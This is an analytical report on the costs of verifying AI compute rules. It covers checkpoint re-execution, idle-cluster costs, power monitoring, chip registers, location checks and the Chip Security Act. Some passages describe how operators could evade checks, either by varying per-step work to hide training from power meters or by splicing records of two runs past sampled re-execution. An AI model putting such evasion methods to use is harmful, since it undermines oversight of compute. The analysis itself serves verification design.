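Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training so they can restart after a failure. An inspector could load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one with the declared data and code, and check whether the result is close to the saved copy. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in 2023. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to models in use, where an inspector would regenerate a random sample of a model's answers.

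Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because accelerators round their results, and the total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Some chips run faster when that order can vary. For models in use, Baker and colleagues expect that an operator could make the computation repeatable at low cost by recording the random numbers it used and calculating with whole numbers. Training is harder to repeat exactly, and the inspector may have to accept small differences.

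### The price of an idle cluster

Inspections could make an operator stop some of its accelerators. A simple formula gives the cost:

idle cost = accelerators × hourly price × hours × share stopped

Stopping a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for 24 hours would cost $6 million at an illustrative rental price of $2.50 per accelerator per hour. At $2 an hour, which Baker and colleagues used for Nvidia's H100 chip in a separate calculation, the cost would be $4.8 million. For a newer chip at $5 an hour, it would be $12 million.

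| What happens at the 100,000-accelerator cluster | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All accelerators stop for one hour | 100,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 percent stop for 24 hours | 120,000 | $300,000 |
| All accelerators stop for 24 hours | 2.4 million | $6 million |
| The operator repeats 1 percent of a year's work | 8.76 million | $21.9 million |

One hour of complete standstill would cost about as much as companies reported for all 21 chemical inspections in BIS's 2025 filing. Hosting costs matter much less. Keeping one escort on duty around the clock would cost about $495,000 a year at BIS's wage rate, roughly the same as two hours of standstill.

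The rental price only approximates the loss. An operator with idle accelerators can move work to them and lose very little, and it saves electricity while machines are off. But a developer racing to finish a model may lose more than the rent if an inspection delays the release.

Stopping 5 percent of the accelerators could stop all of them, because the chips in a large training run work in step and have to wait for one another. If inspectors wanted to open a few racks during a run, the operator would have to swap in spare machines or pause the job. The $300,000 in the table assumes that the other 95 percent keep working.

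Inspectors could see most of what they would want without shutting anything down. Staff can read serial numbers and power meters while the machines run, and security cameras are already standard in data centers. The risk of interruption comes from opening servers, installing monitors, or switching off hardware whose use the operator can't document.

#### Interruptions that happen anyway

Training runs already stop often. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators, with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Most were hardware failures. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training because the system could restart from a recent checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent useful training time for a three-month run on 9,600 accelerators.

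A 24-hour stop would have taken 1.9 percent of Meta's 54-day training period, when Meta was already losing up to 10 percent of its time. In a three-month run like ByteDance's, it would take 1.1 percent, on top of the 3 percent ByteDance lost to other causes. Inspections would therefore become more noticeable as operators reduce other losses.

The comparison shows that operators know how to handle a stop, so a short, planned one is manageable. An inspection stop would still add to their downtime, because accelerators would keep failing at the same rate afterwards. It would add little only if it coincided with maintenance, as at a nuclear reactor during refuelling.

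### How much work inspectors would need to repeat

Repeating 1 percent of a year's work costs as much as stopping the whole cluster for more than three and a half days, so the sample size matters. If the operator falsified a share *f* of the segments between checkpoints and inspectors repeat *n* segments chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 5 percent of the segments are false, repeating 59 gives a 95 percent chance of finding one.

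This number hardly depends on the length of the training run. An operator can therefore make each repetition cheaper by saving checkpoints more often, but must then store more of them. Suppose the example cluster spends 90 days on one run, worth $540 million at $2.50 an hour, and each checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes. Baker and colleagues price a 2-terabyte drive at $90.

| Checkpoints kept | Time between them | Drives | Repeating 59 segments | Total |
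|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | $0.45 million | $31.9 million | $32.3 million |
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | $4.5 million | $3.2 million | $7.7 million |
| 100,000 | 78 seconds | $45 million | $0.3 million | $45.3 million |

The cheapest of these plans costs 1.4 percent as much as the run itself. The true cost could be lower, because the operator could reuse the drives after the check, or higher, because saving a checkpoint also takes time and the drives need servers and backups. If a treaty required operators to repeat a fixed share of each run, such as 1 percent, operators of large runs would pay for more checking than the inspectors need. Repeating a fixed number of segments would cost those operators less.

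Rerunning a random sample of segments doesn't catch every trick. An operator could join the records of two different runs, so that only the transition between them was false, and a small sample would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment to catch this. The tests would add little computing time, but the operator would have to make all its checkpoints available to the inspectors' software.

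The inspecting body might also pay to repeat the work. Baker and colleagues describe small "trusted clusters" of machines that it would supply, secure and use for this. The operator would avoid the computing cost but would have to move its code and data to the cluster, supervise the room and check that only the agreed results left it.

### Monitoring equipment

The proposals give more detail on the number of devices than on their price. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements might require one sensor or network tap for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions worldwide. Inspectors could use one for each rack of servers if they accepted larger errors.

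Installation labor would depend heavily on whether the meters measure each chip, each server or the whole building. If fitting and checking a meter took an hour, putting one on every chip in the example cluster would take 100,000 hours and cost about $5.7 million at BIS's wage rate. One meter for each eight-chip server would take 12,500 hours and cost about $700,000. Metering individual chips might also require redesigning the servers, because the meter has to sit between the chip and its power supply. A few ordinary electricity meters may be enough for the whole building, but inspectors would learn much less from them.

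At the speeds Baker and colleagues consider, a network tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it could store only samples of the traffic. They calculate that storing the prompts and answers of a model in use is much easier and would add roughly 0.01 percent to the cost of running it. For the example cluster, that would be about $219,000 a year if it did nothing but run the model.

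#### One meter for the whole site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a much simpler arrangement on simulated data. Large training runs repeat the same steps, which leaves a regular pattern in the power supply. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected 96 percent or more of the hidden training runs at a site that claimed only to be running finished models, if the operator didn't try to disguise them. It wrongly flagged honest operators 1 percent of the time.

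An operator could hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. This avoided detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but monitoring over a full day detected at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to get equally good results, an expense that only a cheating operator would have.

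False alarms would create work for honest operators. If 0.1 percent of tests gave a false alarm, a site that inspectors tested once a day would have one about every three years. At 1 percent, it would have three or four a year, and staff would have to find records to answer each one. Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI from other heavy computing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone can't tell AI training from climate simulations or financial modeling.

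#### Computing that an operator can't explain

Monitors would also be used to check that an operator's declared work adds up to everything its chips could have done. This resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant, except that nobody can measure exactly how much computing a chip has done. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (the chip's maximum operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

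Suppose the inspectors assume that efficient code reaches 50 percent of a chip's maximum performance, as training commonly does, but the operator's code reaches only 30 percent. The operator's declared work then accounts for 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent, of its chip-hours. The other 40 percent looks like hidden computing, although the operator did nothing wrong.

An inefficient operator would have to explain the difference or improve its code. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use realistic estimates and give technical help. Another of their methods would restrict a common shortcut, in which chips recompute some results instead of fetching them from memory. At the extreme, this restriction would make training substantially less efficient. The slowdown would affect the cluster every day, so it could easily cost more than an inspection. A permanent loss of 2 percent at the example cluster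 would cost about $44 million a year.

#### Staff time

Inspectors may also want to talk to employees. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential interviews and regular visits to an office that the inspecting body controls, so that an employer could not tell who had reported a violation. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of the 1,254 spent half a day a year on a visit, the visits would take about 5,000 hours a year. At $300 an hour, which allows for the high pay of AI researchers, that time would cost about $1.5 million.

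Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that the direct cost of inspecting advanced AI chips would be lower than or roughly similar to the cost of IAEA verification, where "roughly similar" meant less than ten times as high. Ten times the IAEA's regular safeguards spending in 2019 would be about €1.4 billion. The inspecting body would pay most of that, and the figure is not an upper limit on what operators would lose from stopped machines or slower code.

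### The nearest real evidence

The closest thing to an official estimate for large clusters comes from BIS. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report every quarter on advanced AI models and on clusters that had fast enough internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips, the size of the cluster in the worked example.

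BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds and estimated that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, worth roughly $19,000 at the rate BIS uses for chemical firms. This is more than the average chemical declaration takes, but less than half of the 792 hours the NRC allows for accounting and design information at a nuclear plant under safeguards.

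The estimate was a forecast, like the 577 hours that BIS still assigns to each chemical inspection. It covered questions about the safety and security of models as well as clusters, but no visits. BIS never got to compare it with experience because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the agency had issued a final rule.

In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that subjects them to some outside scrutiny. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, they have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models. By 31 January 2027 they must hold a meeting of an independent board committee and set minimum standards for internal controls.

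The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. None of these arrangements has run long enough to show what a full year costs a company.

Once the audits are running, they will show how many staff hours it takes to brief outsiders, give them access to systems and review what they write. They will be less useful for estimating the cost of a treaty inspection. A company can choose its auditor, while a treaty inspector may come from a rival country. Auditors also study models and internal controls, so they have little reason to stop a cluster or repeat a training run. To learn from the audits, governments could ask companies to report what they spent, as American chemical firms must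 do after an inspection.

### What carries over from chemical plants and nuclear sites

Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) compares nuclear and AI verification one tool at a time, and the match is only partial for an operator's costs. Accelerators are separate items with serial numbers, so staff can count them like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, which is the cheapest kind of nuclear accounting. Computing itself leaves nothing to count, so an operator that loses the record of a training run may have no way to show what its chips did that week. A fuel plant that loses its records can still weigh its uranium. Keeping records would therefore matter more at a data center than at a reactor or fuel plant.

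The nuclear record also suggests planning for inspectors before construction begins. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check buildings for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does. If a missing cable route delayed the example cluster's opening by a day, the operator would lose $6 million, slightly more than the interest on a day's delay at the Vogtle reactors.

Of the costs recorded in other industries, hosting costs probably apply best to data centers, because briefings, escorts and document searches should take similar amounts of time at any industrial site. Figures from the chemical industry suggest that hosting a short inspection would cost thousands of dollars. Forecasts made before the first inspections were far too high for chemical companies and too low for British nuclear operators, so an early estimate for data centers could also be too high or too low.

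#### Customers' data

A chemical plant mostly has its own secrets to protect, but a data center also holds its customers' secrets, which may include medical records or classified government information. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their prompts, which would conflict with a duty to store prompts for inspectors. Operators could lose business over this, but the record of chemical and nuclear inspections does not show how much.

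Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem. Small customers could be exempt, large ones could keep their own records and hand them over on request, and operators could delete data after a few days or store only a random sample. Each would complicate the operator's work, and some would weaken the check. Rules about training data would be more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses inspectors reviewing the data, for example to see whether AI had written it.

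The developer's own secret is the trained model, which a thief could copy in full. This makes the model more like a drug company's bacterial strain than a chemical company's production method. If a $540 million model leaked in one inspection out of 1,000, the average loss would be $540,000 per inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions the drug industry's campaign against biological inspections and recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and carefully protecting trade secrets.

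Technology may help more in data-center inspections than it could in biological ones. Inspectors need a living sample in hand to examine it, but software could test a model inside a sealed room and release only a yes or no. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that new tools of this kind could make rules credible without exposing companies' secrets. Many of the tools still need to be built and tested. Until then, operators would have to rely on escorts and covered screens, as chemical companies do.

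Spies could use monitoring equipment to gain access to a data center. Baker and colleagues propose that operators keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take apart a random sample, which is work that chemical companies don't have to do. At the example cluster, a 1 percent sample of the 100,000 taps would be 1,000 devices.

#### Shared buildings

Several companies may rent space in one data center, and a cloud company may divide a single cluster among many customers. As in a chemical park, the site manager may be unable to let inspectors into every tenant's space. Tenants' machines may also share power and cooling, so a meter for the whole site would measure their combined use. The building's owner might have to install separate meters, or persuade tenants who do no AI work to accept inspectors in their halls.

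Operators could avoid this by keeping AI chips in separate buildings. That would simplify inspections, but operators would lose the flexibility to run AI and other work in the same building. Under the strictest proposals, small owners might have to move their chips to a monitored facility and pay rent there.

#### Short-lived hardware

Nuclear plants run for decades, so a camera or a cable route there can stay in use for a long time. Data-center operators replace accelerators every few years, and the next generation may use different connections, draw more power and come in different racks. If the monitors no longer fit, the operator has to install them again. Installing one device per accelerator would take $5.7 million of labor, or about $1.1 million a year if spread over five years. A meter on the building's power supply would outlast several generations of chips.

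Repeating old work also becomes harder once the original machines are gone. An operator might have to keep some old machines running for inspections, or persuade inspectors to accept results from newer chips that round numbers differently. Inspecting soon after each training run would largely avoid this problem.

#### Few sites and large ones

Most American chemical plants are rarely inspected because so many sites share the 20 visits a year. The largest AI clusters would be far fewer, so each would be inspected more often. If a country had 20 of them and they were inspected under the chemical treaty's formula for Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, it would get four visits a year, and each cluster would be inspected about every five years. The proposals for permanent inspectors or constant monitoring go far beyond that, so the largest operators should expect inspections more like those at a nuclear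 reprocessing plant than those at a solvent factory.

These operators could afford the fixed costs. Around-the-clock escorts would cost $495,000 a year, about 0.02 percent of the $2.19 billion value of the example cluster's annual computing. At a cluster with 1,000 accelerators, the same escorts would cost 2.3 percent of the value of a year's computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls and more companies become able to break the rules. A lower threshold would also cover the operators for whom each visit costs the most relative to their size.

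## What verification could cost chipmakers and chip owners

Inspectors at a data center can count the chips there, but an operator could keep more in an undeclared building. Some proposals would therefore track each chip from the factory until it is scrapped. Yonadav Shavit's plan for re-running training also called for monitoring the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Tracking would create work for companies that might never host an inspector, including chip designers such as Nvidia, the factories that make their chips, resellers and owners.

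Governments could ask chipmakers and chip owners to keep a register of who holds which chips, to check where chips are after a sale, and to build in functions that report on a chip's use or limit it. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that aims to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China, has started a public argument about what such duties would cost. The bill is an export control, but it would give companies many of the tasks that a treaty would need.

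### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By 11 November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defense bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose agreement was needed approved adding the act, with minimal changes, to the final defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

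Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is the version that the House sponsor wanted in the defense bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips that companies export or move abroad. This is a reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to China or another barred destination. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip, and the text lists several acceptable methods that would require quite different work from companies.

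| Method | Work at the start | Work every year |
|---|---|---|
| Audits at the buyer's site | Agreeing on access and preparing an inventory | Hosting the auditors and showing them the chips |
| Attestations by a company that controls the chips | Setting up records for every chip | Checking the records and certifying that no chip is missing |
| Location checks over the internet | Writing and testing software, setting up servers | Running the servers and explaining failed checks |

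Earlier drafts gave companies less choice. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes one that required location checks within 180 days, followed by a study of stronger functions, such as slowing a chip down. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website extended the deadline for a related reporting duty from 180 days to a year. The June 2026 text also lets Commerce waive the rules, but only if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its other export powers can't deal with foreign competition.

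The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), mostly covers the government's own spending. The office expected the bill to require the equivalent of 10 full-time employees at $240,000 each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It did not estimate the cost of the security mechanisms, because nobody has a right to an export license and new license conditions therefore do not legally count as a mandate on business. The office considered only the duty of companies without licenses to answer Commerce's questions, and expected this to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. That threshold is more than 400 times what American chemical companies spend each year on declarations and inspections, so the estimate gives little idea of the actual cost.

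Commerce would have to analyze the costs itself in its first report, due 210 days after enactment. Proposed rules would follow by day 270 and final rules within a year of enactment, so companies would have about three months to work out their own costs and object.

### Keeping a register of chips

The bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips could have to supply information for the record.

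A chip designer can easily list its first buyers because it has the invoices, but later sales are harder to follow. Smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A register that recorded only first sales would miss the shipment to China. To catch it, resellers and owners would have to report each transfer, and the designer would need to know what its customers' customers were doing.

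The work resembles keeping nuclear material accounts, with some important differences.

| | Nuclear material accounts | Chip register under the American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What staff count | Fuel assemblies, or uranium and plutonium by weight | Individual chips or servers |
| What changes the total | Receipts, shipments, production and losses | Deliveries, resales, repairs and scrapping |
| How often staff check it | At each change, with a physical count about once a year | "Periodically", with no fixed interval |
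| Who checks the count | IAEA inspectors and the national regulator | Commerce, or companies and auditors it accepts |
| Usual cause of a discrepancy | Measurement error | Clerical error |

Chips are as easy to count as fuel assemblies, but a treaty would still need a threshold for how many missing chips should concern inspectors, similar to the IAEA's "significant quantity" for nuclear material. If clerks got 0.1 percent of the entries wrong at the 100,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier examples, 100 chips would appear to be missing. Without an agreed threshold, the owner might have to search for every one.

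Sampling would keep the physical check cheap. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, inspectors who picked 299 serial numbers at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. At five minutes per chip, checking the sample would take about 25 hours of staff time and cost $1,400 at BIS's wage rate. Checking all 100,000 chips would take more than 8,000 hours and cost about $470,000.

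Recording routine chip replacements could cost more than inspecting a sample of chips. If 5 percent of an owner's 100,000 accelerators failed each year and each replacement took 15 minutes of paperwork, the owner would spend 1,250 hours a year on paperwork, or about $71,000. A company that repairs chips for many owners would have similar work, and would also have to prove that it had thrown away each dead chip.

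### Checking where chips are

Some location checks rely on a chip's ability to prove its identity with a secret key. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

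A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a busy network can cause the same delay as a long distance. Honest owners can therefore get false alarms, though smugglers can't make a distant chip answer faster. If one chip in 10,000 failed its daily check for an innocent reason, the example cluster would have ten failures a day. At half an hour each, handling them would take 1,825 hours a year, worth about $103,000. The June text would let Commerce require reports of such failures, after giving companies reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism.

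#### What the industry objects to

John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip lobby, opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He called them complex and costly, and feared they would undermine trust in American chips. In 2025, trade associations had argued that tracking would have to work for tens of millions of chips and servers, and that many data centers have no steady internet connection. They wanted the government's standards agency to study the technology before Congress required it.

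The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that delay-based checks often can't determine a chip's exact location. It also warns that constant monitoring would take resources from research, but gives no figures.

The sponsors dispute that tracking may be infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking, and independent experts agreed. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. Foster later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff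 never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

The sponsors can point to audits and attestations for sites without an internet connection, so Neuffer's complaint about "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms doesn't fit the June text very well, though he made it three weeks before the House committee approved its version of the bill. His complaint about cost is stronger, because a test on a few chips doesn't show what it costs to monitor millions.

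#### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia already offers software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of what verification would require. Nvidia announced it in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the power use, temperature and errors of customers' chips. The owner installs a small program on each server that can read data but not change settings, and the program sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the program's code.

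On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software remains optional for other owners. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would establish the chips' location during government audits (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). It did not announce a penalty for refusing (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

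The software would probably be cheap for a large owner. If installing and testing it took 200 hours at the example cluster, the labor would cost about $11,300. Installing the meters discussed earlier, one per server, would cost about $700,000. But the owner also has to let its supplier see how heavily it uses its chips, and the owner may consider that a trade secret. The integrity check works only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, so owners of older chips may need visits.

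The software now covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the example cluster alone contains. This is good evidence that monitoring is possible, but it doesn't show how the cost would grow if monitoring had to cover millions of chips in many countries.

### Functions that limit a chip

Chip designers object more strongly to functions that could stop a chip from working. Foster originally planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes two designs from the research institute RAND. One would let a chip do a limited amount of work before its owner had to renew a license. The other would limit which other chips a chip could connect to, making it harder to assemble a large cluster.

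Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit any built-in control. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip designed to give the American government access, which failed in the 1990s after researchers found flaws. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers control, but it compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

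Supporters answer that the bill does not require such controls. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The June text is weaker than that. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or to require location checks that need new hardware. Commerce must also study possible improvements, including their effect on performance, within two years of enactment and then annually for three years, and may make some of them compulsory.

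A built-in function could cost chip owners much more than designers. If 50 engineers spent two years on it at $300 an hour, the rate used earlier for AI researchers, the designer would pay about $60 million, or $12 per chip across 5 million chips. But if the function slowed each chip by 1 percent, owners would lose $219 per chip every year, with chip time valued at $2.50 an hour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects such a function to require extra components, power and processing but doesn't estimate the slowdown, which matters more than any other figure here.

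The designer would also have to fix security flaws for as long as customers used the chip. A license server would need to work all the time, because an expired license could stop a whole training run.

Buyers may also avoid chips they suspect could be used to spy on them. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, which Nvidia denied. Eastland reports that Nvidia had $2.4 billion in revenue from less advanced chips in the Chinese region in the three months to October 2026. Losing a tenth of these sales would reduce its quarterly revenue by $240 million and its profit by less.

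### Counting chips at the factory

If a factory made chips without recording them in a register, nobody would notice later that they were missing. The Chip Security Act does not address this, because it exempts companies that only make chips for others. A treaty meant to find secret stocks would probably need inspectors, or at least cameras and seals, at the factories.

Inspectors could check production with something like a chemical plant's mass balance, which compares the material that goes in with what comes out. Chips start out as dies, small rectangles on a round silicon wafer, and some don't work. A factory that processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each has 42,000 good chips if 70 percent of the dies work. If it declares that only 65 percent work, it can hide 3,000 chips. To catch this, inspectors would have to see the test results or watch staff destroy the rejects. The share of working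 dies is commercially sensitive because it reveals how well a factory's process works and what its chips cost to make.

Letting inspectors onto the production floor would be more disruptive. A single particle can ruin a die, so everyone who enters has to wear protective clothing, and the operator would have to clean or ban the inspectors' instruments. This is probably manageable, since technicians from equipment makers such as ASML already service the machines there. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because one factory often makes chips for several competing designers and would have to protect all their designs as well as its own methods.

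Stopping a chip production line could cost more than stopping a computing cluster. A factory that finishes 50,000 wafers a month and sells them for $15,000 each would lose $25 million in sales for each day of production it couldn't make up. It might also have to scrap wafers that had waited too long between steps. Prices and volumes vary widely, but losses like these are why an operator would resist any inspection that touched the machines.

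Inspectors could avoid imposing most of these costs by counting chips after manufacture, when workers test them and package them with memory. Each chip gets its own identity at that stage, and the workspace does not have to be as clean. Operators would still have to let inspectors follow wafers between buildings, which may belong to different companies in different countries. A packaging plant might need permanent cameras, as a nuclear plant that handles plutonium does, while the wafer factory would need occasional visits.

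### What a treaty would change

Chipmakers face other export rules whose costs have little to do with verification. Another measure in the defense bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign against a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored that bill, said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign. If he is right, that could have paid for about 88,000 hours of compliance work at BIS's rate. The spending shows how much Nvidia valued the sales and can't be used to estimate the cost of tracking chips.

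Export controls also cost companies money through licensing delays. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia systems for International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He did not yet know whether it would slow his business. If a license held up 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, the buyer would lose $18 million in rental income at $2.50 an hour each, far more than it would spend on the paperwork.

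A treaty could avoid such delays by letting companies sell first and report afterwards. It would also treat competitors more equally. The Chip Security Act applies only to chips outside the United States, and it can't directly bind a Chinese chipmaker that sells in the same markets. A treaty would have to cover chips inside its member countries too, so foreign rivals would share the burden. West German nuclear companies and American chemical companies wanted the same thing when governments negotiated inspections of their industries.

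The broader coverage would include owners the American bill leaves out, among them the operators of most large American clusters. Their duties under a domestic law would not be conditions of an export license, so the Congressional Budget Office would probably have to count the cost of complying. Companies could also end up reporting the same chip to Commerce and to an international body under different rules. They would save work if both accepted the same form, as some nuclear operators would if Euratom and the IAEA stopped repeating each other's checks.

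Companies might object more to who could read the register. A complete list would reveal Nvidia's customers, the size of their orders and the location of their largest clusters. American companies may be willing to share this information with their own government but not with an organization whose staff come from rival countries. The inspecting body could keep the sales records encrypted and decrypt only the entries it needed to check, which would reveal less about the companies but make a missing chip harder to trace.
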